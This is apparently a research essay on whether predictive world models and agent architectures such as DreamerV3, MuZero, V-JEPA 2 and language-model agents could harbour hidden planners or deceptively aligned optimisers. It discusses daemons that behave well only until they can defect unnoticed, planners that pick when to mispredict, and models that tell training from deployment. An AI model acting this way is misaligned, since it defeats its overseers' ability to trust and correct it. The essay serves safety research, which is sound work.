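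A predictive model can derive some facts from others without having a goal. Suppose that storing every fact takes 1,000 bits, whereas storing only the basic facts takes 600 and a general method for deriving the rest takes 250. A predictor that uses those facts and that method to output the answer takes about 850 bits. A planner needs both too, plus perhaps 50 bits for a goal and for the reasoning that leads from the goal to accurate predictions. At 900 bits, the planner is shorter than a world model that stores everything, but longer than the predictor without a goal.

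Christiano's agents avoid this objection because their intelligence evolves from simple laws, given unlimited running time, and so takes no extra bits to specify. A neural network runs too briefly for life to evolve inside it, so any planning machinery has to be in the weights or arise from a short computation.

Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether a general learning program could ever be the shortest predictor. One thought that a program that finds a specific predictor and then runs it would almost never be the shortest way to implement that predictor. Another replied that a description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than a learning program. The reply is reasonable if the program has access to enough past data to recover the facts it doesn't store. Even then, a learning program doesn't need a goal of its own.

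### What the planner has to compute

Running time also counts against a program. One way to include it is to add the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, so that doubling the running time adds as much as one more bit of length. Suppose the 900-bit planner takes $2^{200}$ steps to compute its prediction, while the 1,000-bit world model takes only $2^{10}$.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂(steps) |
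|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1,000 | 2^10 | 1,010 |
| Planner | 900 | 2^200 | 1,100 |
| Faster planner | 900 | 2^50 | 950 |

Length alone favours the planner by a factor of $2^{100}$, but adding the time penalty favours the world model by $2^{90}$. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about $5 \times 10^{34}$ years to finish the planner's computation. But the penalty is mild. Any 900-bit planner that takes fewer than $2^{110}$ steps still beats the world model, and the faster planner in the table does so by a factor of $2^{60}$.

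Networks have a stricter limit, because their designers fix the amount of computation in each pass before training begins. A network with ten billion weights performs very roughly $2^{33}$ multiplications in a pass, so even the faster planner would not fit into one. But ordinary training doesn't reward a network for using less computation than the limit allows, so a planner that fits would be penalised for its running time only if it took up capacity that could improve the predictions.

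Limited computation would also make it harder for an agent inside the predictor to understand the system it wants to influence. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that Christiano's argument requires that understanding the prior well enough to control it take less computing power than using it. A reader replied that such gaps are very common, since nearly every problem has a range of algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency.

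Good average accuracy would not exclude a planner either. One of Wyeth's commenters favoured a version of Solomonoff induction with strict limits on length and time, because it still has a bound on its total error. Another pointed out that a planner could stay within the bound and choose carefully when to be wrong. In the example above, the planner starts with $2^{100}$ times the weight of the world model if only length counts. It could pick the ten occasions that mattered most and give the true outcome a probability of 1/1,000 on each before the world model's weight caught up.

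### Can the smallest circuit contain a harmful optimiser?

A strong enough penalty on computation might still prevent deception, because a deceptive model has to work out what its trainers want in addition to pursuing its own goal. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the hope that a sharp penalty could eliminate this extra computation.

Christiano made the question precise in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, in the older sense of an unintended optimiser. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops. Each gate takes up space and computes on every run, so the number of gates measures both storage and computation.

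He suspected that it couldn't. A daemon that predicts well for reasons of its own has to work out whether it should predict well. A smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and just predict well, and then it could never decide to stop. This argument is hard to turn into a proof because the reasoning about the goal may be hard to separate from the reasoning about the data. In an extreme case, cryptography could obscure the structure so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could derive the smaller circuit from the daemon.

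Wei Dai noted in the discussion that the argument doesn't cover every daemon. The smallest circuit for spreading genes might pursue food and friends directly, because working backwards from reproduction each time would be wasteful. It would then keep pursuing them in an environment where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and said he thought such daemons much more likely but also much easier to deal with, since testing in a wider range of situations could reveal them. His argument was about a daemon that performs well only in order to survive, and would look for the first chance to defect without anyone noticing.

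Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives a counterexample. Consider many tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples", with different examples each time. The smallest circuit that solves them all may contain a learning algorithm, which searches for a suitable model and then runs it. To keep the circuit small, the search must use little computation, but the search that uses the least needn't find the smallest or fastest model, and might find one that is short but slow. If short models are sometimes deceptive, the circuit could behave deceptively on one of the tasks.

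Hubinger then merges the collection into a single task that starts at random in one of the original tasks. This doesn't change any circuit's average performance, so the smallest circuit that performs well enough is also unchanged. That circuit will behave deceptively whenever it starts in the problematic task.

This proves something only if learning is the way to solve the tasks with the smallest circuit, and if the learning goes wrong on at least one of them. A commenter observed that the proof doesn't use any properties of search or deception, so its conclusion rests mostly on those two assumptions. Another asked why the smallest circuit wouldn't contain the finished models directly. People use machine learning because they don't know the solution in advance, whereas the smallest circuit is the best one possible, whether or not anybody could find it. Hubinger replied that a table of stored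 solutions grows with every task, so for a large enough set it would be bigger than a learning algorithm. His example was finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, for which it seems hard to do better than gradient descent.

In a later comment on his original question, Christiano called this "a reasonably convincing negative answer". He still saw some hope for penalties on computation if the model applied the same precautions to its own internal search. A similar condition could matter for a world model that learns the layout of an unfamiliar building from a few minutes of video, because a speed penalty on the whole network would not automatically make the results of that internal learning safe.

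*Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) also allows that some speed penalty might prevent deceptive alignment. But on the related problem of getting a model to report what it knows, it found that many additional penalties helped, but none worked without a preference for simplicity as well.

### Counting the possible goals

The solution that gradient descent finds depends on what it can reach in small steps. It doesn't list programs and choose among them by length, but it may still favour simple functions, because more settings of the weights might produce them. How closely this resembles a preference for short programs has to be tested on networks, and can't be derived from the mathematics of Solomonoff induction.

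Counting arguments for deception rely on a similar idea. Few goals match what the designers intended, but deceptive alignment could let a model with almost any long-term goal perform well in training. Possible deceptive models therefore far outnumber aligned ones, so training seems likely to produce a deceptive one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has learned its training examples perfectly and faces ten new yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 ways to answer them, all consistent with the training examples. Only one is entirely correct, and only 11 contain at most one mistake. A set of answers picked at random would be half right on average, but trained networks usually do much better. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't count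 possibilities as if they were all equally likely.

In a related discussion, Belrose asked how anyone had established a non-arbitrary measure on the space of possible minds. Belrose also suggested that models trained on similar data might converge on similar concepts and values, as unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features.

Hubinger replied that we should count programs rather than functions. A one-kilobit program has nearly $2^{1000}$ two-kilobit equivalents, because the second kilobit can contain almost anything without affecting the output. A program that memorises its training examples has to use much of that space to list them, so it has fewer equivalents. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise, and Hubinger thinks it still supports the worry about deception. One critic answered that this was speculation about how bit strings relate to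 real networks, and that they had expected evidence about the networks' own parameters.

Even if Hubinger is right about how to count, having many possible goals helps planners only to a limited extent. Specifying one of a million equally long goals takes about 20 bits, so each version of the planner gets about a millionth of the weight it would have if its goal needed no bits. All the versions together therefore weigh as much as one planner whose goal needs no bits. In the earlier example, if 20 of the planner's 50 extra bits specify its goal, the other 30 still reduce the combined weight. The planners together weigh $2^{-880}$, while the predictor without a goal weighs $2^{-850}$, about a billion times more. The counting argument is more worrying for agents whose intended goal is long and complicated than for a predictor, which only has to be accurate.

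A more modest defence of counting arguments is that a specific goal is only a small part of the space of possible goals, so anyone who expects training to produce it should explain why. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a different goal.

### Asking for help when models disagree

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda try to limit the harm that a bad model could do, without having to identify it. Their *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a Bayesian system that imitates a human demonstrator. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it observes more behaviour. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any of the most probable models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the system asks the demonstrator what to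 do.

Suppose the delivery robot is imitating a human operator. One plausible model gives a 20% chance of turning left and an 80% chance of turning right, and another gives 70% and 30%. The robot makes each turn with the lower of the two probabilities, so it turns left 20% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and asks for help the other 50%. If the second model contains a hidden planner whose goal is to make the robot turn left, the planner can't raise the probability of a left turn above 20%. It can only cause more requests for help, and whenever the operator answers "right", the second model becomes less probable relative to the first model, which is accurate.

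Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how likely an event can be with the imitator in charge if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. Requests for help also quickly become rarer. The proof requires the system to consider an accurate model of the demonstrator and give it a reasonable prior probability. Someone also has to be available to answer the requests.

Hubinger found the approach promising but objected that real training is a local search. Gradient descent adjusts one network and doesn't keep a large population of models with a probability for each, so there is no accurate model to block a deceptive one. He expects training to remain a local search even when computing power is plentiful, because local search is so much more efficient. If a deceptive model is easier to find than an accurate one, training may find the deceptive one even though the accurate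 one exists.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of learning agents, replied that any effective learning algorithm has to approximate Bayesian reasoning to some extent. Engineers could train several networks from different random starting points and ask for help when the networks' predictions differ. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same false prediction and comparing them would not reveal the error.

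Kosoy also suggested training a single network on a wide range of artificial environments until it learned to make predictions only when it could be confident. A deceptive network could pass this training if it could tell the artificial environments from the real world. Kosoy argued that it couldn't tell them apart if the real world were effectively another sample from the same distribution. Hubinger accepted the logic but doubted the assumption would hold for any competitive system, since text from the internet is enough for a model to work out things like the current year.

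## How is each part of a model-based agent trained?

Gradient descent changes a weight only if some loss depends on that weight. Whether training could build a planner inside a world model therefore depends on which losses are used to train it. In some agents, only prediction errors change the world model, while in others, training also adjusts it to help the agent choose actions. Language-model agents have no separate world model.

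The differences show up in a tiny environment. An agent is in a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C. It starts in A and can move left or right, but moving left in A leaves it where it is. Entering C earns a reward of 1, the only reward available, and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to go right twice. Under that policy, B has a value of 1 and A has a value of 0.9.

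### DreamerV3

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind agent that learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. DreamerV3 has three networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. All three learn from stored sequences of the agent's experience while it continues to act.

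At each step $t$, an encoder in the world model turns the image $x_t$ into a compact code $z_t$. A recurrent network carries a summary $h_t$ of what has happened so far, including the agent's actions. From $h_t$ alone, a dynamics predictor guesses the code before the encoder has processed the image. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, other parts of the world model reconstruct the image and predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The loss is

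$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid z_t,h_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t))\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p(z_t\mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

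The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is high when the world model gave a low probability to the actual image, reward or continuation flag. The dynamics and representation losses both measure the KL divergence between $q$, the encoder's distribution over codes after processing the image, and $p$, the predictor's distribution beforehand. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same.

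The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the training program uses the value inside it but treats that value as a constant when calculating gradients. In the dynamics loss, the encoder's output is the constant, so only the guess moves towards it. In the representation loss, the guess is the constant, so the encoder moves towards codes that are easier to predict. If the encoder gave every image the same code, that code would be perfectly predictable but useless. Hafner and colleagues avoid this by switching off both divergence losses once they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), while reconstruction forces the code to keep information about the image.

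Suppose the agent is in B and moves right, and the dynamics predictor had given C a probability of 0.2. The encoder then identifies room C with certainty, so the divergence is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61 nats. Raising the probability of C to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.11. With the 1-nat threshold, training would stop at a probability of 0.37 in this toy case, but a real code has many variables, so 1 nat is a small part of the total. The calculation doesn't depend on whether C is good or bad for the agent. The world model must also learn that C brings a reward of 1, but it learns this as a fact about C, like the colour of the walls.

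The critic learns mostly from imagined experience. Starting from stored states, the world model and the actor generate sequences of about 15 steps. For each state in a sequence, the program calculates a return

$$R^{\lambda}=r+\gamma c\,\big((1-\lambda)\,v'+\lambda R'^{\lambda}\big)$$

and trains the critic to predict it. Here $v'$ is the critic's own estimate for the next state and $R'^{\lambda}$ is the return calculated for that state. DreamerV3 sets $\lambda$ to 0.95, so it relies mostly on the imagined rewards and only slightly on the critic's estimate until the sequence runs out.

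At the start of training, the critic outputs zero for every state. An imagined walk from A to C gives B a return of 1, because the episode ends at C, and gives A a return of 0.9 × (0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.855. Once the critic has learned that B is worth 1, the return for A rises to 0.9.

The actor has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t\left[\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t^{\lambda}-v_t}{\max(1,S)}\right)\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)]\right]$$

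The difference $R_t^{\lambda}-v_t$ is the advantage, or how much better an imagined sequence turned out than the critic predicted. $S$ scales down large returns, and the entropy term H adds a small bonus for varied actions. Suppose the actor still wastes some steps, so the critic's estimate for A is 0.85. If we count only the imagined rewards, going right twice returns 0.9, an advantage of 0.05, and training makes "right" more likely in A. Bumping into the left-hand wall first returns 0.81, an advantage of −0.04, so "left" becomes less likely.

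When DreamerV3 acts, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. *Dream-MPC* (2026) calls this kind of policy "purely reactive" and proposes improving action sequences when the agent acts, using gradients calculated through the world model. In Millidge's terms, the DreamerV3 actor is an amortised optimiser, because possible futures are compared during training.

### Where the gradients stop

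The actor's loss changes only the actor. If it could also change the world model, training could easily raise imagined returns in the corridor without improving the actor's behaviour, by making moving left in A appear to lead straight to C. The stop-gradient around the advantage prevents this. *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, from PyTorch's documentation, adds that the program detaches the stored states from the world model before imagination begins, so the actor's loss can't train the encoder through them either.

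The critic is an exception, because Hafner and colleagues also train it on recorded sequences, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined ones. In PyTorch, the inputs to this extra loss can stay attached to the world model. If they do, the loss partly trains the encoder to make future returns easy to read from the world model's representation. In the corridor, that means marking A as two steps from the reward, and in a large maze it could mean working out something close to the shortest route.

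DreamerV3 doesn't seem to depend much on reward and value gradients to shape its representation. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, tested this on 14 tasks by stopping either those gradients or the reconstruction gradients from doing so. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, whereas many earlier agents had learned only from task-specific signals. The experiment measured only performance, so it doesn't rule out that value gradients lead the world model to learn some route-finding.

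Reconstruction makes the world model use capacity on visual details that don't matter to the task. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes a variant of DreamerV3 that drops the pixel loss and learns its representation by predicting values and past actions instead. This saves capacity, but it makes value a main training signal for the world model. MuZero, an earlier system, relied on value even more in training its model.

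### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind agent with a designed planner. MuZero had to learn a model of each game, but it matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi.

In MuZero, a representation function turns the observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy, which gives a probability for each next action. To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a promising sequence of imagined actions, adds one new state to the tree and updates the estimates along that sequence. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games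 and 50 in Atari video games. It favours the actions that the search visited often.

For training, the program encodes an observation from a recorded game and applies the dynamics function to the next five actions that the agent actually took. It then compares the outputs with three targets:

$$L=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\text{error}(r_k,u_k)+\text{error}(v_k,z_k)+\text{error}(p_k,\pi_k)\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

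Here $k$ counts the imagined steps, and each error is small when its two entries agree. The predicted reward $r$ should match the observed reward $u$. The predicted value $v$ should match $z$. In board games $z$ is the final result, and in Atari it is the reward over several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. The predicted policy $p$ should match $\pi$, the policy that the search produced at that point in the game. The last term keeps the weights small.

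MuZero's loss has no term for predicting observations, so the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or correspond to the true state of the game. As Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, the agent can learn its own version of the game, as long as planning with it works well. All three prediction losses send gradients back through the dynamics and representation functions, so what helps MuZero choose actions directly shapes its "world model".

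Suppose the walls of room B are blue on some days and green on others. The DreamerV3 loss goes up if the code leaves out the colour. The MuZero loss doesn't, so MuZero's hidden state for B can omit it. But the value of 1 and the move favoured by the search, going right, must be easy to read off from that hidden state.

Researchers describe such models as value equivalent. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, a model is value equivalent to the environment if

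$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[r+\gamma v(s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{environment}}\big[r+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

for every policy in $\Pi$, every function $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$ and every starting state. A model in which the room after A contains a piano would pass this test if the piano made no difference to the values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models pass as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true dynamics remain. With limited sets, a model can be right about values while being wrong about observations.

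*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero using a stricter version of this idea, which requires the model to give each policy its correct long-run value. A simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error in these values, so reducing that loss to zero would guarantee correct values for the policies in question, but not for other policies.

### What MuZero's model contains

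Several groups have looked inside trained MuZero models. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) reports an experiment on MountainCar, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The hidden state had four dimensions, so the researchers could project it into three and draw it. At the start of training, all the paths through the hidden space lay in nearly the same place. Near the end of training, the space reflected essential parts of the car's motion, although every training signal came from rewards. But the path the dynamics function predicted diverged from the path the representation function produced from real observations.

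In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. They trained agents on small-board Go, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined steps but were blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred or disappeared much sooner. The agents still played well because the search could compensate for some of the errors, although very large searches made play worse.

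The decoder's loss also trained the hidden states, so these agents may have stored more visual information than an ordinary MuZero would. Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on play. The Go agent's rating was higher with the decoder (about 1,089, compared with 1,000 without it), but the average Breakout score was lower (359, compared with 383).

In the study most relevant to hidden planners, *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how well MuZero's learned model evaluates actions. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The predictions got worse the further a policy departed from those that had collected the training data. MuZero's search partly avoids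 this problem because its learned policy steers it towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

He and colleagues suspect that the dynamics function works less as a simulator than as a richer way of representing policies and values. They summarise an earlier study by Hamrick and colleagues, which found that planning helped MuZero mainly during learning, and that in most domains a trained agent did little better with search than with its policy network alone. In their own experiments, search helped substantially throughout training, but they point out that some of the improvement may have come from the value network, which evaluates the ends of the imagined sequences.

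Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that a trained MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing moves from the policy network alone. They suggested that this network had learned "to internalise the benefits of search". We therefore can't assume that MuZero's designed planner does all the planning while the model only predicts. The same losses train both the model and the policy that guides the search.

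### The designs of LeCun and Byrnes

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture but doesn't report a working agent. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts how that state will change. A cost module measures how bad a state is. The designers write its fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and its trainable part, the critic, estimates future intrinsic cost. The actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task.

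The world model would be a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes the available observation and the one to be predicted, then tries to predict the second code from the first. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains that predicting codes instead of pixels avoids modelling unpredictable noise in the environment. Like the DreamerV3 encoder, a JEPA could learn to give every observation the same code, because that would make prediction easy. LeCun therefore adds training terms that keep the codes informative.

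The critic would learn from the memory, by comparing a past state with the intrinsic cost that followed. When the agent faces a choice, the actor searches for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost. It can do this by calculating how the predicted cost would change if the actions changed slightly, which involves sending gradients backwards through the world model. These gradients change the proposed actions but not the world model's weights. The actor can later learn to produce good actions directly by imitating the results of its own searches.

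The configurator makes this separation less certain. It can adjust the world model to suit a task, and LeCun leaves open how it would learn to break a task into smaller goals. If engineers trained the configurator on task success, its adjustments to the world model would depend on what helped the agent succeed, even though the world model's weights were trained only on prediction.

Byrnes presents his assumed design in *My AGI Threat Model* as a natural extension of systems such as MuZero. Its training signals are closer to those of LeCun's proposal, however. The world model learns from prediction error: if a dropped ball bounces unexpectedly, the world model will expect a bounce the next time. The value function learns from reward, through some more general form of temporal-difference learning. The basic version updates the value of a state whenever the agent moves from it to a next state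 $s'$:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big]$$

Each time the agent walks through the corridor, value spreads one room further back from the reward. Suppose all values start at zero and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first walk, the step from A to B changes no values, and the step from B to C raises the value of B to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from A to B raises the value of A to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the step from B to C raises the value of B to 0.75.

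The reward function is ordinary code and doesn't learn. It can take any input the programmers choose, such as whether someone is pressing a button. The value function can only evaluate concepts that the world model already contains. If the world model has no concept of room C, the value function can't assign C a value, and the planner can't aim for it. But the value function can evaluate abstract ideas that a simple reward function can't score.

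By default, Byrnes imagines training as one extremely long episode that begins with random weights. Learning never stops, because a capable agent has to keep using new ideas. If it learns a concept in a conversation, the world model has to retain it and the value function has to learn when it is useful. The agent must also be able to divide problems into parts. If it wants a better microscope and realises that a smaller laser would make one possible, the smaller laser has to acquire a high value too. Continual learning removes one of the conditions for deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues listed, since the agent would have no reason to expect the threat of modification to end.

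The world model learns from prediction error alone only if the value function's errors send no gradients into the concepts the value function reads. Designers may allow such gradients simply because they help the agent learn, as in DreamerV3. Anyone applying Byrnes's argument to a particular system would have to check its code for these gradients.

### Would computing a plan lower the loss?

The answer differs from module to module.

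| Module | Input | Target | What changes its weights | Would computing a plan lower its loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 world model | Images and past actions | Next code, image, reward, continuation | Prediction losses, and possibly the critic's loss on recorded data | Only to predict someone who plans, or to help the critic |
| DreamerV3 critic | World model's state | The actor's future return | Critic losses | Possibly, to forecast the return |
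| DreamerV3 actor | World model's state | Actions that beat the critic's estimate | Actor loss | Yes |
| MuZero dynamics function | Hidden state and an action | Reward, value and the search's policy | Reward, value and policy losses | Yes |
| World model in LeCun's and Byrnes's designs | Observations and a proposed action | What happens next | Prediction error | Only to predict someone who plans |
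| LeCun's critic, Byrnes's value function | World model's state | Later cost or reward | Errors in those estimates | Possibly, to forecast the cost or reward |
| LeCun's actor, Byrnes's planner | Predictions and their estimated value or cost | Actions with good predicted results | Success at finding such actions | Yes |
| LeCun's configurator | The task and the current state | Unspecified | Unspecified | Depends on the target |
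| Intrinsic cost, reward function | Whatever the designers choose | None | Nothing | No, because it doesn't learn |

An ordinary world model receives the action as an input, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will choose. In the corridor, the correct output for "in B, moving right" is "C", whether or not moving right is a good idea. A network that first worked out the best route would do extra computation and produce the same output.

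The critic does have to anticipate the agent's choices, because it is trained to predict the return the actor will get. If the actor usually turns back at B, a critic that based its estimate on the best route would overestimate the value of A and have a higher loss. Planning could still help the critic in a large building if the actor takes sensible routes, because a short search might predict the actor's return better than a stored estimate.

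The case for planning inside the model is strongest for MuZero. Its policy target is the output of a search, so a dynamics function that did some of that search internally could match the target more closely. Such a planner would be a mesa-optimiser, but the plans that lower the loss are plans for earning reward, which the designed search is also built to find. A different goal would need another source, such as an ambiguity like that of the red doors.

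### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which combines the world model and the agent in one large transformer, the kind of network also used in language models. Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game during training. In tests, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and obtained diamonds in 0.7%.

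Training has three phases. First, the transformer learns to predict video, given the players' mouse and keyboard actions where available. Hafner and colleagues then insert "agent tokens", additional inputs that specify a task such as mining iron, and small networks learn to predict the recorded actions and rewards from these tokens. Finally, the agent practises in imagination with reinforcement learning, which updates only the small policy and value networks and leaves the transformer frozen.

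Parts of a transformer exchange information through attention, which designers can block in chosen directions. In Dreamer 4, the agent tokens receive information from everything else but send none back. The current task therefore can't directly influence the predicted video, although the actions can. Hafner and colleagues consider this crucial for avoiding "causal confusion". If the world model had access to the task "reach C", it might learn from recordings of successful players that people with this task end up in C. It could then predict C even after a move to the left, and an actor practising inside it would not learn which moves work.

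The choice of training data protects the predictions in a similar way. Half of the sequences in the later phases show a player completing one of the agent's tasks, to help the agent learn them. The video prediction loss uses only the other half, a uniform sample of all the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". If every recording showed a player arriving in C, the world model would have little chance to learn about dead ends.

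Blocking attention doesn't block gradients. In the second phase, the losses for predicting actions and rewards train the transformer along with the video loss, so the weights that predict the next frame also learn to support predictions of what a skilled player will do. The transformer is learning to imitate recorded actions here, and in the standard version no gradient from reward maximisation reaches it. Hafner and colleagues mention that training the whole transformer in the final phase brings small additional benefits but takes more compute. That version would expose the world model to gradients from reward maximisation, although it would need to keep the video loss to preserve the model's predictions.

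Training on video without action labels is another reason a world model might compute plans. Dreamer 4 needed action labels for only about 100 of its 2,541 hours of video to get more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy that labelling all of it would bring. Where the actions are missing, the world model has to predict what the player will do as well as how the game will respond. Working out that the player is digging towards iron would lower its loss. As with the woman carrying a parcel, the goal in that calculation belongs to the person in the recording.

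### V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, implements part of LeCun's proposal. In its first stage, an encoder and a predictor learn from more than a million hours of internet video. The program hides parts of each video, and the predictor learns to predict the codes of the hidden parts from the visible ones. A slowly changing copy of the encoder provides the target codes, with a stop-gradient on them. In the second stage, the engineers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the robot's actions change the codes.

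To give the robot a task, an engineer supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a photograph of room C in the corridor example. A search program tries sequences of actions in the predictor and looks for the one whose predicted code is closest to the picture's code. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence it found, and then the search starts again.

V-JEPA 2 has no reward, critic or learned actor, so success at a task never changes any weights. Among systems that have been built, it closely matches a world model that learns only to predict and is used by a designed planner. LeCun's 2026 lecture slides contain a design with the same split between learned prediction and designed planning.

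### Language-model agents

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) notes that Dreamer 4, like a large language model, learns from a large and varied dataset before reinforcement learning improves its behaviour. In a language model, however, the policy and the world model are the same network.

In the first stage, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word (more exactly, the next token, which may be part of a word). For a text $w_1,\dots,w_T$ the loss is

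$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=-\sum_{t}\ln p_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

Suppose the text is "She was looking for room C, so she went right, and came to room B." The same weights must learn something about what people choose, to predict "right", and something about how the corridor is laid out, to predict "B".

Reinforcement learning then trains the network on its own attempts. It might receive a description of the corridor, write a few sentences of reasoning, and give the command "go right". A program carries out the command and returns a description of the next room, and at the end it checks whether the agent has reached C. In its simplest form, the loss for an attempt with advantage $A$ is

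$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}=-A\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{model's own words}}\ln p_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

If an attempt goes better than expected, training makes every word the model wrote in it more likely, including the reasoning. Computing a plan helps the agent reach C, so this loss favours planning in the same weights that predict what the corridor is like. Engineers can't use a stop-gradient to separate planning from prediction, because the network has no boundary between a world model and an actor where they could put it.

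Developers commonly leave the environment's replies out of this second loss. The loss then corrects errors in the model's internal prediction of the next room only when they lead to a worse result. Many training methods also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, which preserves some of its earlier predictions without testing them against the corridor.

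## Why might a separate planner make a hidden one unlikely?

LeCun's proposal and Byrnes's own design both separate the world model from the parts that evaluate and choose. On 10 May 2023, in the discussion under *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes considered whether a world model in such an agent might be "secretly harboring a full-fledged planning agent". He thought this was quite unlikely in model-based reinforcement learning and that designers could mitigate it effectively. He added that the answer depends a lot on the details of the system.

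Byrnes was more worried about an ordinary failure, in which every part does its job and the result is a plan to kill people. A commenter agreed that misaligned rewards were the first problem to address, and that some versions of planning inside the world model were unlikely in practice, but distrusted the labels on the parts. Byrnes replied that he could rename the reward function "function #5829" and still explain step by step why the algorithm would try to kill us. His claim rests on what each part computes and how training updates it, which is also what the commenter wanted to examine.

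The comment supports the claim only by referring readers to the opening of *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, which mentions some reasons in passing. Byrnes's other writing and the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues contain more. The six arguments in these sources vary greatly in strength.

### A structure suited to modelling

In July 2022, in another discussion of LeCun's architecture, Byrnes wrote that he was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain just a world model. His main reason was that designers can tailor its data structure and algorithm fairly narrowly to that job.

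He is most confident about probabilistic graphical models. A model of this kind is a network of variables, with links that record how each depends on others. Suppose the delivery robot's model has one variable for the door, which is shut 70% of the time, and one for the camera image. The image is dark 60% of the time when the door is shut and 20% of the time when it is open. After a dark image, the probability that the door is shut is

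$$P(\text{shut}\mid\text{dark})=\frac{0.7\times0.6}{0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.2}=0.875$$

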